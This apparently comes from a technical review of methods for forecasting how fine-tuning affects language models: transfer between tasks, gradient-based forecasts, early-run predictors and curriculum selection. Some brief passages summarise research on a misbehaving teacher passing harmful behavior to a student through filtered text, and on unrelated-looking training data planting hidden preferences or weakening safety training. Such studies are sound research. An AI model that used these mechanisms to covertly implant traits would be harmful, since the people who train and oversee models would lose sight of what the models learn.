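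The training recipe also affects transfer. Raising the adapters' rank from 8 to 128, which lets them make more complex changes, increased the average gain from 0.49 to 0.92 points, but the share of tests that lost at least a point also rose, from 3.8% to 18.8%. Updating all the weights instead of training an adapter gave nearly the same average gain, but individual scores moved in the same direction under both methods in only about 67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Noise probably accounts for some of the disagreement, because many of the changes are small and one point is only four questions on a test of 400.

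Sometimes the training method changes the amount of transfer but not its pattern. In another experiment, Askin and colleagues used a misbehaving teacher model to train a well-behaved student, after filtering out harmful text. With OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, 26% of the student's answers were harmful after it imitated the teacher's text, and 36% were harmful after it learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Under both methods, harmful behavior spread more easily across subjects than across kinds of request. In the earlier comparison by Huan and colleagues, however, switching from imitation to reinforcement learning reversed the effect of mathematics training on coding.

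The size of the losses varies most. The largest average loss in the benchmark table is 0.43 points, whereas training on sentiment lowered Llama-3.2-1B's translation score by up to 99%. Li and colleagues updated all the weights, but this is unlikely to be the main reason for the larger losses, since doing so made little difference on average in Dymkiewicz and colleagues' tests. More plausible reasons are that Li and colleagues trained on 9,900 to 36,000 examples instead of at most 300, and that their tasks required very different kinds of output.

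Larger models may not forget less. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* cites *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs During Continual Fine-tuning*, in which forgetting got worse as models grew, and work by Haque, in which some models degraded sharply while others barely changed. Except in the materials-science study, no model in these experiments had more than 32 billion parameters, so the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

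### What this means for the rule of practice

A knowledge-tracing model of fine-tuning needs separate effects for transfer from task A to task B and from B to A, and it has to allow negative effects. Classic Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) assumes that mastery never falls, so it can't represent the drop in Llama-3.2-1B's performance. Adding forgetting that depends only on the amount of training on other tasks wouldn't be enough, because the drop depends heavily on what the model trains on.

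The third premise holds only in a limited form. When the checkpoint and training recipe are fixed, training effects can be fairly repeatable. Sachdeva and colleagues found little variation between random seeds, and the broad pattern of transfer stayed similar when they trained for a quarter, half or three quarters of the usual number of steps. But while BKT uses the same rule for all learners, the rule for language models can change with the base model, the training method and what the model has already learned.

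Estimating the rule therefore takes many measurements. A matrix for 50 tasks has 2,450 entries off the diagonal, and they describe only one model and one recipe. A forecaster could replace them with 100 averages, 50 for how much each dataset usually helps and 50 for how much each test usually gains. In the benchmark experiments, these averages would capture the large gains on Global-MMLU but miss any effect specific to one combination of dataset and test. A developer who switches to a new base model could reasonably start from such averages, but would need new measurements before trusting the sign of any individual effect.

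## Predicting a model's response to training

Measuring a new transfer matrix for every base model would take a lot of compute. A developer could instead start from existing test scores. By analogy with students, the developer would estimate the checkpoint's skills from its answers, then use the relations between skills across many learners to infer how training on one skill will affect another.

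### Two checkpoints with the same scores

Suppose two checkpoints have identical scores on every test. A developer fine-tunes both on task A with the same recipe, and the score on task B rises 6 points in one and falls 2 points in the other. A forecaster who sees only the original scores has to predict the same change for both. A prediction of +2 keeps the larger error as small as possible, but it is still 4 points off for both.

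Liu and colleagues prove this for any number of tests at once:

larger of the two errors ≥ ½ × distance between the two responses

The distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences across tests. They also prove that an exact forecast from scores is possible only if all checkpoints with the same scores respond identically to training.

This undermines the analogy's fourth premise, that relations between skills in learners' answers show how training on one skill affects another. Even a forecaster who knew those relations perfectly would use them to make the same forecast for any two checkpoints with the same scores. The premise could still be roughly right if checkpoints with similar scores usually responded similarly to training. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it is simple geometry and contains no data about real models. More tests would also help, since fewer pairs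 of checkpoints would have the same scores on all of them.

A student's response sequence shows how the answers changed with practice, but a checkpoint's current scores don't show how the model changes with training. A developer can get this information by training copies of the checkpoint and measuring how their scores change.

### Four trial runs from copies of the checkpoint

Liu and colleagues make four copies of each checkpoint and train each copy for eight steps on 32 examples of a different synthetic task: mapping data between formats, chaining two rules, rewriting symbols, or aggregating tables. They measure performance on mathematics, code, science, reading and general text before and after training, which gives 20 changes for each checkpoint.

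They measure token loss, the average negative log-probability the model gives to each token of the reference answer. Loss can reveal changes too small to change a single answer, so it suits such short training. However, loss may fall without the score ever rising.

They have two ways of using the trial results to forecast the effects of eight steps of training on real benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school math), MBPP (short Python programs), SciQ (science questions) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage).

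One approach is to fit a linear regression for each benchmark that predicts the five changes from the 20 trial changes, using data from model families in which the researchers have already measured the benchmark's effects. Each regression has 100 weights.

The other, called the operator, needs only four numbers per benchmark. It assumes that training on the benchmark acts like a mixture of the trial tasks, with the same weights for every measure and every checkpoint. Suppose there are two trials, and in the known families mathematics training behaves like 0.5 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. If the trials change a new checkpoint's coding measure by +0.04 and −0.10, the forecast for coding is 0.02 − 0.08, or −0.06. If they change its reading measure by +0.10 and +0.05, the forecast for reading is +0.09.

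Liu and colleagues developed the method on 81 of their 135 checkpoints, from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. They finalized all their forecasts for the other two families, GLM and Granite, before training on any of the benchmarks.

### How well the trial runs predicted

The table gives error in standard deviations of the responses in the known families. Direction is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of gains and the share of losses that a method gets right. This measure excludes changes too small to distinguish from noise.

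| Forecast based on | GLM error | GLM direction | Granite error | Granite direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current scores | 1.339 | 0.366 | 1.172 | 0.654 |
| Average response of the known families | 0.939 | 0.569 | 0.692 | 0.535 |
| Trial runs, linear map | 0.712 | 0.571 | 0.544 | 0.535 |
| Trial runs, operator | 0.624 | 0.754 | 0.634 | 0.657 |

On Granite, the linear map cut the error from 1.172 to 0.544, which reduces the squared error by 78%. But current scores are a weak baseline. Ignoring the new checkpoint and predicting the average response of the known families at the same stage of training is more accurate. Compared with that average, the linear map reduces the squared error by about 40% in both families, which is still a useful gain.

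The scores may perform poorly because model families split text into tokens differently. This means token losses are not quite comparable between families, so a formula fitted to some families can be badly wrong for another.

How much of the improvement depends on the individual checkpoint is also unclear. Liu and colleagues shuffled the trial results among checkpoints of the same family and refitted a version of the linear map that also uses current scores. With OLMo as the test family, the unshuffled results cut the squared error by 79% compared with predicting from current scores alone, but more than half of the shuffled versions did at least as well. On Qwen and Mistral, the unshuffled results did better than nearly all the shuffled versions, but only by a small margin. The trial runs may therefore mostly measure how a family tends to respond to training.

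A developer who wants to know whether coding will get better or worse cares most about the direction of the change. On GLM, the operator raised accuracy on direction from 0.366 to 0.754. However, 169 of the 184 changes that counted were gains, so always predicting a gain would have been right 92% of the time, with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.5. The operator's advantage depends on predicting some of the 15 losses correctly. On Granite, the operator scored 0.657, almost the same as the 0.654 for current scores. The linear map had the smallest error on Granite but was worse than current scores at predicting direction.

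When GLM trained on science questions, the operator also predicted the wrong direction for all 28 changes that counted, while the linear map got every one right from the same trial results. Repeated training runs gave the same directions each time, so noise can't explain the failure. The likely problem was the mixture for science, because different sets of known families gave mixtures that partly pointed in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues then used the development families to choose between the two methods for each benchmark. On Granite, this combination had an error of 0.554, slightly worse than using the linear map for every benchmark.

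None of these figures measures transfer separately. Of the 20 combinations of training benchmark and measure, 16 involve a measure that the benchmark doesn't directly train. The appendices give accuracy by benchmark and by measure, but not for those 16 alone. General text is the only measure outside all four benchmarks, and on GLM all 108 of its changes were too small to count as gains or losses.

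The trial runs also save no training in this experiment. Four of them take 32 steps, as many as training on all four benchmarks, so the researchers could have measured the results directly. The method would save training if a developer had more than four datasets to consider, or if short trials could predict the results of much longer training. The second possibility is still open because Liu and colleagues varied the length of the trials and the benchmark runs together. When they did, the operator's error nearly tripled between four steps and sixteen.

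A cheaper method did almost as well in development. Two training steps on the benchmark itself gave an error of 8.07, compared with 7.77 for the linear map, and an accuracy on direction of 0.671, compared with 0.675 for the operator. (These errors are much larger than those in the table mainly because of Mistral, which responded very differently from the other two families.)

### A forecast from gradients

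The operator's mixing rule has a justification in calculus, which also leads to a forecast that requires no trial runs. The gradient of the loss on task A, written g_A, is a list with one number for each weight in the model. Each number gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A plain gradient step on A changes the weights by

change in weights = −step size × g_A

For a small step, the effect on task B is the change in each weight times the rate at which that weight affects B's loss, added up over all the weights:

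change in loss on B ≈ −step size × (g_A · g_B)

The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Suppose a model has two weights, with g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (1, −2). With a step size of 0.01, the first weight falls by 0.03, which lowers B's loss by 0.03. The second falls by 0.01, which raises B's loss by 0.02. Overall, B's loss falls by 0.01, as the formula predicts, since the dot product is 3 − 2 = 1. If g_B had been (−1, 2), B's loss would have risen by 0.01.

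The sign of the dot product shows whether tasks that share components will help or hurt each other. The formula also explains the operator. If the gradient for mathematics is 0.5 times one trial task's gradient plus 0.8 times another's, then a small step on mathematics changes every measure by 0.5 times the first task's effect plus 0.8 times the second's.

The dot product is the same in either order, so a small training step on A should lower the loss on B as much as an equal step on B lowers the loss on A. Measured transfer is often lopsided, though, as it was between Portuguese and Spanish. Some of the difference may come from turning losses into scores, because the same change in loss can flip many answers on one test and few on another. Longer training and the choice of optimizer can also make transfer lopsided.

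The formula predicts the effect of a single training step very well. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) compared a gradient product of this kind with the exact change in loss after one step, at a series of checkpoints, and found an almost perfect linear relationship.

### Tracing effects to training examples

Researchers first used related ideas to identify which training examples matter, replacing g_A with the gradient of a single example. Among these methods, Liu and colleagues list influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, and LESS, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024 to select instruction-tuning data. LESS ranks examples by their expected effect on a target task and accounts for the optimizer.

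Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, are instead fitted to the results of completed training runs. Researchers train many models on different subsets of a dataset, then fit a formula that predicts a model's output from which examples were in its training set. In a simple linear version, an example gets a weight of 0.2 if including it raises the score on a test question by 0.2 points on average. When the subsets are random, this is a randomized experiment on training examples, and tutoring records lack an equivalent experiment on exercises. The method can require a very large number of training runs.

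*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reduces that computation by using gradients to estimate the effect of training on each subset. It relies on the first-order approximation, the kind of straight-line forecast described above, and measures the approximation's error on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

### Where the gradient forecast breaks down

Most developers use AdamW rather than plain gradient steps. AdamW divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradient, so its first step moves every weight by about the same amount. In the two-weight example, both weights fall by 0.01. The change in the first weight lowers B's loss by 0.01 and the change in the second raises it by 0.02, for a net increase of 0.01. With plain steps, the same gradients predict a decrease in B's loss. A forecaster can correct for this difference by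 using the optimizer's actual step in place of g_A.

Distance is a harder problem. In the earlier example, a single adjustable weight starts at 0, and the loss on each task is the squared distance between the weight and that task's ideal value. If the ideal value is 1 for A and 0.4 for B, the starting gradients are −2 and −0.8, and their product is 1.6.

| Step size | New weight | Predicted change in B's loss | Actual change |
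|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.80 | +0.20 |

The small step lowers B's loss by almost exactly the predicted amount. The large step overshoots B's ideal value and raises B's loss, although the formula predicts a drop larger than the starting loss of 0.16. Trial runs have the same weakness, because a few steps on A could improve B even if a full training run would damage it.

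In real models, forecasts can break down fairly suddenly as the weights move further. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) moved the weights in one layer of Qwen3-4B along a gradient and measured how the model's preference for an answer changed. The forecast of this change was close up to a distance of 0.01 and broke down at 0.1.

Training can harm a skill even when the dot product is zero, because the gradient changes as the weights move. Training that starts out harmless to the skill can later change weights that the skill depends on. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) uses this argument to explain how fine-tuning on an apparently unrelated task could weaken a model's safety training.

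Predictions fail sooner for sequences of tasks than for single tasks. A training step on A changes the gradient for B, so the order of training matters. In the one-weight example with a step size of 0.25, training on A and then B leaves the weight at 0.45, while training on B and then A leaves it at 0.60, a difference that the additive tracer can't represent.

In *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) measured these effects in nine models with 82 million to 7 billion parameters. The forecast for a single gradient direction typically held in every model up to the largest distance in their main tests. But for over a third of the combinations of model and task pair, the order of two updates began to matter at shorter distances. The main directions of the tasks' gradients also rotated within 16 to 80 training steps, so a forecaster can't rely on a single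 measurement of them for a long run.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko could calculate the size of the order effect almost exactly from the curvature of the two losses, as long as they used the same examples for the calculation and the measurement. When they used separate examples to estimate the curvature, train the model and test the result, they could not show that the calculation had any predictive value. Forecasters are always in this second situation because they want to predict performance on new questions.

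Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested whether an accurate local model can predict forgetting over a whole training run. They trained models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on new facts and tracked 64 facts that each model already knew. For each fact, they measured the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most probable wrong one. The model has forgotten the fact when this gap falls below zero. They then changed the weights slightly in eight directions, repeated the training, and recorded how each gap changed.

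A linear formula based on these nudges predicted the effects of new nudges with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998 at the standard learning rate. But all five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on the formula failed on new data. In the smallest model, forgetting a single fact required a weight change about 18 times larger than any used to check the formula. Even for small weight changes, the formula's accuracy depended on using plain gradient steps. Under Adam, the effects of the nudges stopped scaling proportionally after about ten steps.

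They also prove a counterpart to the theorem about equal scores. Two training processes can match in every local measurement around a checkpoint, to any chosen level of detail, and still differ in how likely they are to cause forgetting two steps later. More precise measurements of the starting checkpoint therefore can't guarantee a correct forecast for a long run.

Su and Zhang had more success with the modest goal of putting an upper limit on the chance that a model forgets a particular fact. Their full method gives a useful limit only when the fact's sensitivity to the nudges changes little during training, relative to how far the fact is from being forgotten. The full method's limits held in all 112 conditions they tested, whereas a simpler version that ignored changes in sensitivity failed in 14. A developer could use the full method to identify facts that are probably safe, but not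 to forecast a benchmark score.

Evidence on whether gradients predict forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning is mixed. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) trained models on questions they had answered wrongly and tested them on questions they had answered correctly. Some of the correctly answered questions had gradients that opposed those of the training data. Among these, forgetting was concentrated in the third with the strongest opposition rather than the third with the weakest. However, Jin and Ren found almost no correlation between gradient similarity and forgetting in OLMo-1B. The two results are compatible because comparing the extremes can reveal a relationship that is too weak to predict whether a model will forget an individual question.

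*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the gradient forecast for material unlike the training data differed between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the forecast was mostly positive, and fine-tuning could improve performance on that material. In two Qwen models, the forecast was weaker and changed sign from layer to layer, and performance on that material fell. With only three models, this is at most a hint that developers can use gradients to identify checkpoints at risk of such a decline.

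### Forecasts from the dataset and the first 100 steps

TuneAhead runs the beginning of the actual training and predicts the outcome using patterns learned from past runs, rather than extrapolating from a single point. Luo and colleagues describe each planned run by 24 numbers. Fourteen describe the dataset, such as its size, its share of near-duplicates and how poorly the base model predicts the text. The other ten come from 100 steps of real training, such as how steadily the loss falls. One of these ten is the drop in performance on an unrelated task, a direct early measurement of forgetting.

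An ensemble of decision trees then predicts the final score on MMLU, a broad academic exam. The table shows the root-mean-square error on 370 runs held out for testing.

| Information used | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Extrapolation from early loss | 7.43 |
| Dataset descriptors only | 3.50 |
| First 100 steps only | 3.38 |
| Results from small proxy models (ProxyLM) | 2.11 |
| Dataset descriptors and first 100 steps | 1.47 |

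With all 24 numbers, 95.1% of the predictions were within 3 points of the actual MMLU score. Every run started from the same model, so an error in the predicted final score is also an error in the predicted change from the starting score. The training data came from general instruction datasets rather than MMLU, so these are predictions of transfer to one outside test.

It is less clear whether TuneAhead learned how tasks relate. The reported figures imply that final scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points, and only 44% of the test runs finished above 50%. Many runs probably damaged the model badly. One ended at 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and reached 48.7% after the researchers lowered the learning rate, adjusted the optimizer and cleaned the data. The most influential inputs were the stability of the loss and its sensitivity to small changes in the weights. A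 predictor can detect unstable training or poor data without information about which skills MMLU shares with the dataset.

The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because versions of the same source data could appear in both the training and the test set. Luo and colleagues made their dataset versions from shared sources by taking subsets, selecting subjects, adding wrong labels and generating similar examples, and then split the runs at random. A dataset from a new source might be harder to predict.

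A developer would need a separate predictor for each base model and each outside test. Luo and colleagues trained separate predictors for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-0.5B, on data from 400 and 450 runs respectively, but the errors were still 5.02 and 3.75 points. They attribute these larger errors to the smaller number of runs.

Descriptions of a dataset can miss effects that appear only when a particular model trains on it. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) studies datasets designed to have such effects. The researchers screened training texts so that they seemed unrelated to a certain animal, leader or place, fine-tuned a model on them, and then measured how often the model named that animal, leader or place as its favorite. A keyword search would find nothing relevant in these texts, so a forecast needs some way to measure how the model itself reacts to them.

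### How much anyone can know before training

Three of TuneAhead's authors have also studied the limits of such forecasts. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, split the expected squared error of the best possible forecast into two parts:

expected squared error after c steps = intrinsic limit + optimization variance after c steps

The intrinsic limit is the uncertainty that would remain even if the forecaster watched the entire training run. Optimization variance is the additional uncertainty from seeing only the first c steps. If the intrinsic limit is 1 and the optimization variance is 16/√c, both in squared percentage points, the total after 4 steps is 9. The typical error is the square root of the total, or 3 points. The total falls to 5 after 16 steps (a typical error of 2.2 points) and to 3 after 64 steps (1.7 points). Quadrupling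 the number of steps halves the optimization variance but leaves the intrinsic limit at 1.

They prove that, under certain conditions, optimization variance can't fall faster than a power law of this kind. The proof assumes that training has settled into a stable region, so it doesn't cover abrupt changes early on. Where the proof applies, no predictor can remove all the uncertainty after a few steps.

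TuneAhead's results are consistent with this. Adding data from the first 100 training steps to the dataset descriptors cut the squared error by 82%, but adding another 100 steps made almost no difference.

How long a developer should watch training before predicting its outcome depends on the task. For sentiment classification, the developer can predict nearly everything from the dataset and a handful of steps. For GSM8K's mathematics problems, uncertainty falls slowly because training can plateau for a long time before it improves. For a third group of tasks, uncertainty remains large however long the developer watches. In the risk-decomposition study, Luo and colleagues found that probes of 100 steps put 90% of tasks in the same group as their full analysis did, compared with 69% for probes of 25 steps.

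Uncertainty was estimated from the spread of results across 1,500 runs at each probe length, and the estimates were then adjusted so that they could never rise as probes got longer. This adjustment partly builds in the downward trend, which is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. It does not create the differences between tasks in how fast uncertainty falls.

They also attribute the intrinsic limit partly to a mismatch between the data and the model, but that attribution doesn't follow from their definition. If a badly matched dataset ruins the model every time, the outcome is easy to predict, so the intrinsic limit is close to zero.

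These limits apply to the result of a single run, whereas transfer is an average over many runs with the same data. TuneAhead averages three runs for each target score, which reduces the variance caused by independent random differences between runs to a third. A developer can therefore predict a dataset's average effect more precisely than the result of any one run, if there are enough past runs to learn from.

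## Choosing training data from estimated mastery

A developer choosing between datasets only needs to know which one will help more. Suppose the forecasts are gains of 10 and 6 points, and the real gains would be 4 and 2. The forecasts are much too high, but they still rank the datasets correctly. Choosing data is therefore an easier test of the student model than predicting scores. If estimates of mastery contain anything useful about training, they should at least help a developer decide what to train on next.

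Tutoring programs such as the Lisp tutor have from the start used estimates of a student's mastery to choose exercises, but the choice gets harder when training on one task also affects others.

A selection method can use links between tasks in two ways. It can share evidence between tasks, so that a wrong answer in geometry also lowers its estimate of mastery in trigonometry. It can also estimate transfer of learning, such as how many points geometry training would add to the trigonometry score. Only the second use requires results from training, or a substitute such as gradients.

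### Selecting exam questions by their information

Guo, Zhuang and colleagues, in *From Diagnosis to Generalization* (2026), used item response theory to choose training data for models that answer high-school exam questions. Their dataset has 10,000 training questions and 4,000 test questions in each of seven subjects. They first fine-tuned a model on one "home" subject. They then used their method, CASS, to choose 6,000 of the 60,000 training questions in the other six subjects for further training. They repeated this with each subject as the home subject and averaged the results.

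CASS starts by estimating the fine-tuned models' mastery. The models answer each question in four versions: the original, one with the options shuffled, one with different letters for the options, and one with the options before the question. A model that always picks the first option might get the original right but will probably get some of the others wrong. Guo and colleagues then fit the multidimensional item response formula to the average scores, using 200 abilities.

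Next, CASS ranks the questions by Fisher information, which measures how precisely an answer would reveal the model's ability. With a single ability,

information = discrimination² × P(correct) × (1 − P(correct))

For a question with a discrimination of 1, the information is 0.25 when the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and 0.09 when the chance is 90% or 10%. Doubling the discrimination quadruples the information. The highest-ranked questions should therefore be ones that separate strong models from weak ones and that this model gets right about half the time.

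Finally, CASS sorts the chosen questions into groups by estimated difficulty and trains the model on the easiest group first and the hardest last.

The table shows accuracy for LLaMA3-8B. DEFT chooses questions whose text resembles the home subject's, and LESS selects instruction data using gradients.

| Added training data | Home subject | Other six subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 52.9% |
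| Random questions | 65.2% | 54.9% |
| DEFT | 64.9% | 55.7% |
| LESS | 66.5% | 55.8% |
| Highest estimated difficulty | 66.9% | 55.6% |
| CASS, trained in random order | 67.4% | 56.0% |
| CASS, trained from easy to hard | 67.7% | 57.8% |

The right-hand column shows how well the model learned subjects it had just practiced, because all the added questions came from those six subjects. Guo and colleagues instead treat the column as a measure of generalization to new subjects.

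The home subject is a better test of transfer because none of the added questions belonged to it. Training on CASS's questions raised the home score by 2.9 points, compared with 0.4 for random questions, which lowered the score when the home subject was history or chemistry. CASS's advantage over random questions was smaller for models that started with higher scores. It was 1.4 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.4 for Qwen2.5-7B, and chance could explain the latter.

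On the other six subjects, much of CASS's success comes from the order of the training questions. With its questions in random order, CASS beat LESS by only 0.2 points, and the paper doesn't report how LESS or random selection would perform with an easy-to-hard order. On the home subject, the order made little difference, and nearly all of the gain came from the choice of questions.

Choosing well may not have required a model of ability. Taking the questions with the highest estimated difficulty gave most of the same gain on the home subject. Taking those with the lowest raw accuracy worked less well, at 65.9% on the home subject. Guo and colleagues did not try the questions with raw accuracy closest to 50%, which would be the natural comparison for a method that favors uncertain answers.

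The ability estimates also come from very few models. Guo and colleagues mention five base models, so with seven subjects there were at most 35 fine-tuned models. The formula has 201 parameters for each question (200 discriminations and one difficulty), so it can reproduce almost any set of 35 scores exactly. When it does, the estimated chance of a right answer is little more than the score the model already got.

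### A ranking formula that always gives zero

The formula that Guo and colleagues print for ranking questions can't rank them. With several abilities, Fisher information is a table of numbers instead of a single one. The entry for abilities 1 and 2 is

P(correct) × (1 − P(correct)) × discrimination₁ × discrimination₂

Guo and colleagues give each question a single score by taking the determinant of this table. For two abilities, the determinant is the product of the two diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. Suppose a question has discriminations of 2 and 1 and the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The diagonal entries are 1 and 0.25, and the other two are both 0.5, so the determinant is 1 × 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.

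The determinant is zero for every question whenever there is more than one ability, and Guo and colleagues use 200. It measures how precisely all the abilities can be estimated together from the answers, but a single question gives information about only one combination of them. A high score on one question might come from strong algebra or strong reading, and there is no way to tell which from that answer alone.

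Either the program that ranked the questions computes something else, or the ranking came from rounding errors. Two common fixes are to add up the diagonal entries or to add a small constant to each of them before taking the determinant. Both would rank questions by P(correct) × (1 − P(correct)) times the sum of the squared discriminations, which is probably close to what Guo and colleagues intended. Another fix is to score whole sets of questions, since the combined table for at least 200 sufficiently varied questions can have a determinant above zero. This would favor a varied set over 6,000 questions that all measure the same thing.

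### Why an informative question may teach little

Fisher information, even when calculated correctly, measures how much a model's answer to an item would reveal about its mastery. The developer needs to know how much training on that item would improve the model. Similarly, an optician learns the most about a patient's eyesight from the line of the chart that the patient can only half read, but rereading that line doesn't improve the patient's eyesight.

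Guo and colleagues justify their choice with a theorem that more Fisher information allows a more precise estimate of ability. The theorem doesn't support their claim that the chosen questions will expand the model's abilities, because ability is fixed in the formula, which has no term for what the model learns from a question.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering question X correctly and a 10% chance of answering question Y correctly. X has a discrimination of 2 and an information of 1, while Y has a discrimination of 1 and an information of 0.09. Y could still be far better to train on, even though X is about eleven times as informative. X might be a long multiplication that the model gets right or wrong depending on whether it makes a careless slip, while the written solution to Y might introduce a formula that the model has never used and that helps with fifty other questions.

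A question with a wrong answer key can still help measure ability, but training on it teaches the model something false. If strong models usually give the true answer, they will score worse on the question than weak models, so its discrimination is negative. Information depends on the square of the discrimination, so a value of −2 is as useful for measuring ability as a value of 2, as long as the formula allows negative values.

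CASS shares evidence between questions, because all the answers help to estimate the same 200 abilities. It doesn't estimate how training on one question would affect the others. Its gains on the home subject suggest that informative questions can also be good training data, at least in this dataset, but the item response model doesn't explain why.

### Inferring success on tasks nobody has tried

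A method can track which tasks a learner is currently improving on, rather than look for informative questions. Hsiao, Roberts and colleagues (2025) did this for small reinforcement-learning agents in *Automating Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning using a Skill-Based Bayesian Network*. They used three agents: one that navigates a grid, a simulated two-legged walker, and a simulated robot arm that opens doors. None is a language model, but the method is one of the most direct uses of a task-skill map to plan training.

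An expert lists the skills, such as moving, avoiding walls and opening doors, and specifies which ones each environment requires. The network follows the DINA rule, under which an agent succeeds with probability 1 − λ if it has every required skill and λ otherwise. Unlike in DINA, some skills have three levels instead of two. For example, picking up a nearby key requires level 1 in moving, while picking up a distant key requires level 2.

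Suppose λ is 0.1 and an agent has every skill except possibly avoiding walls, which it has with probability 0.5. It then fails in a room with a wall. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it can avoid walls falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45), or 0.10. The predicted chance of success in a room with both a wall and a locked door falls from 0.50 to 0.18, even though the agent has never been in such a room. (The actual program fits the mastery probabilities to a whole batch of attempts at once.)

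To choose the next tasks, the program compares its current estimates with those from the previous round:

priority = (estimated success now − estimated success last round)²

If the estimate for one task rose from 0.3 to 0.5 and the estimate for another rose from 0.3 to 0.4, the first task's priority is 0.04, four times the second's 0.01. The program averages the resulting shares with those from the previous round to keep the mix of tasks from changing too abruptly.

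In the experiments, agents trained with this curriculum did better than agents trained without one. After training on small grids, they succeeded 93% of the time on a much larger grid, compared with 82% without a curriculum. On a door heavier than any in training, the robot arm earned a reward of 240 instead of 150. The benefit was clearest for the walker, which never reached a positive reward without a curriculum but did with this one.

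The network shares evidence between tasks, but it doesn't estimate transfer of learning. For example, it doesn't estimate how much practice with walls will improve the agent's ability to avoid them or to open doors. The program gives priority to tasks on which the agent has just improved, on the assumption that they are good ones to practice next. It squares the change, so a task on which the agent got worse by the same amount gets the same priority.

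Hsiao and colleagues compared their curriculum with random tasks and with a deliberately bad curriculum, but not with one that tracked each task separately. The results therefore show that choosing tasks by recent change can help, but not how much of the benefit comes from the links between skills.

### Problems that a model solves half the time

Reinforcement learning provides a better reason to train on problems of medium difficulty. In a popular method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a language model attempts each problem several times and gets a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The method then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

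advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If every attempt at a problem succeeds or every attempt fails, no attempt has an advantage over the others, and the problem contributes nothing to training.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, show that for a model with success rate p, the average size of the advantage is

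2 × √(p × (1 − p))

This is 1 at a success rate of 50%, 0.6 at 90% or 10%, and 0.2 at 99% or 1%. The formula contains the same p(1 − p) as Fisher information, but here it describes training itself. The argument doesn't carry over to CASS, because in supervised fine-tuning a written solution can teach a model something even when the model fails the problem every time.

Chen and colleagues divide the training problems into categories, usually by difficulty, and keep a score for each one. After every training step, they update the score of each category they sampled:

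new score = α × latest average advantage size + (1 − α) × old score

If α is 0.5, the old score is 0.6 and the latest result is 0.8, the new score is 0.7. Categories with higher scores get more problems in the next batch, but the others still get some, in case they have become more useful. Computer scientists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who must find out which of several slot machines pays best while playing them.

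The researchers trained two models on three kinds of puzzle: reaching a target number with arithmetic (Countdown), logic puzzles about who owns what (Zebra), and inferring a rule from three examples (ARC-1D). The puzzles had four levels of difficulty, and the researchers kept the hardest for testing. They also trained the models on competition mathematics and tested them on several exams, including AIME 2024.

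| Test | 3B model, random order | 3B model, curriculum | 7B model, random order | 7B model, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, hardest level | 47.9% | 54.2% | 56.6% | 55.5% |
| Zebra, hardest level | 28.5% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| ARC-1D, hardest level | 31.3% | 38.1% | 43.6% | 41.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 10.0% | 13.8% | 17.5% |

The curriculum beat random order in eight of nine comparisons for the smaller model and six of nine for the larger one. Some of the gaps are tiny. For example, the smaller model's gain of 2.5 points on AIME 2024 is less than one problem, because the test has only 30. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger model benefits less because it can already make progress on hard problems without a curriculum.

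Training in a fixed order from easy to hard did much worse on some tests. The 3B model trained this way scored only 32.1% on the hardest Countdown puzzles, probably because it spent too long on problems it could already solve. This makes it harder to generalize from CASS, where training from easy to hard helped.

The benefit was clearer when the smaller model trained on all three kinds of puzzle together, with a separate category for each combination of puzzle and difficulty. It reached 32.7% accuracy on the hardest ARC-1D puzzles, compared with 25.1% for random order, and 31.2% on the hardest Zebra puzzles, compared with 25.4%. With random order, performance on Countdown also collapsed partway through training.

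Like classic BKT, the method doesn't share evidence between categories or estimate transfer. If training on Zebra puzzles makes the model better at Countdown, the Countdown score stays the same until the program next samples a Countdown problem, and the new score doesn't show what caused the change.

The score also doesn't really track mastery. A category the model solves 10% of the time gets the same score as one it solves 90% of the time, since both give an average absolute advantage of 0.6. The developer can choose useful problems without knowing which success rate applies. But the score measures only how strongly a problem pushes the model's weights, not in which direction, so it can't be used to predict whether another task will benefit.

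### Sharing evidence through a tree of problems

*Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) extends this approach by linking similar problems. The method runs every training problem through the language model and records the activity in one of its middle layers. A clustering program then groups problems with similar activity and keeps dividing the groups until it finds no further structure. This produces a tree, with broad topics near the top and individual problems at the bottom, without requiring an expert to supply a task-skill map.

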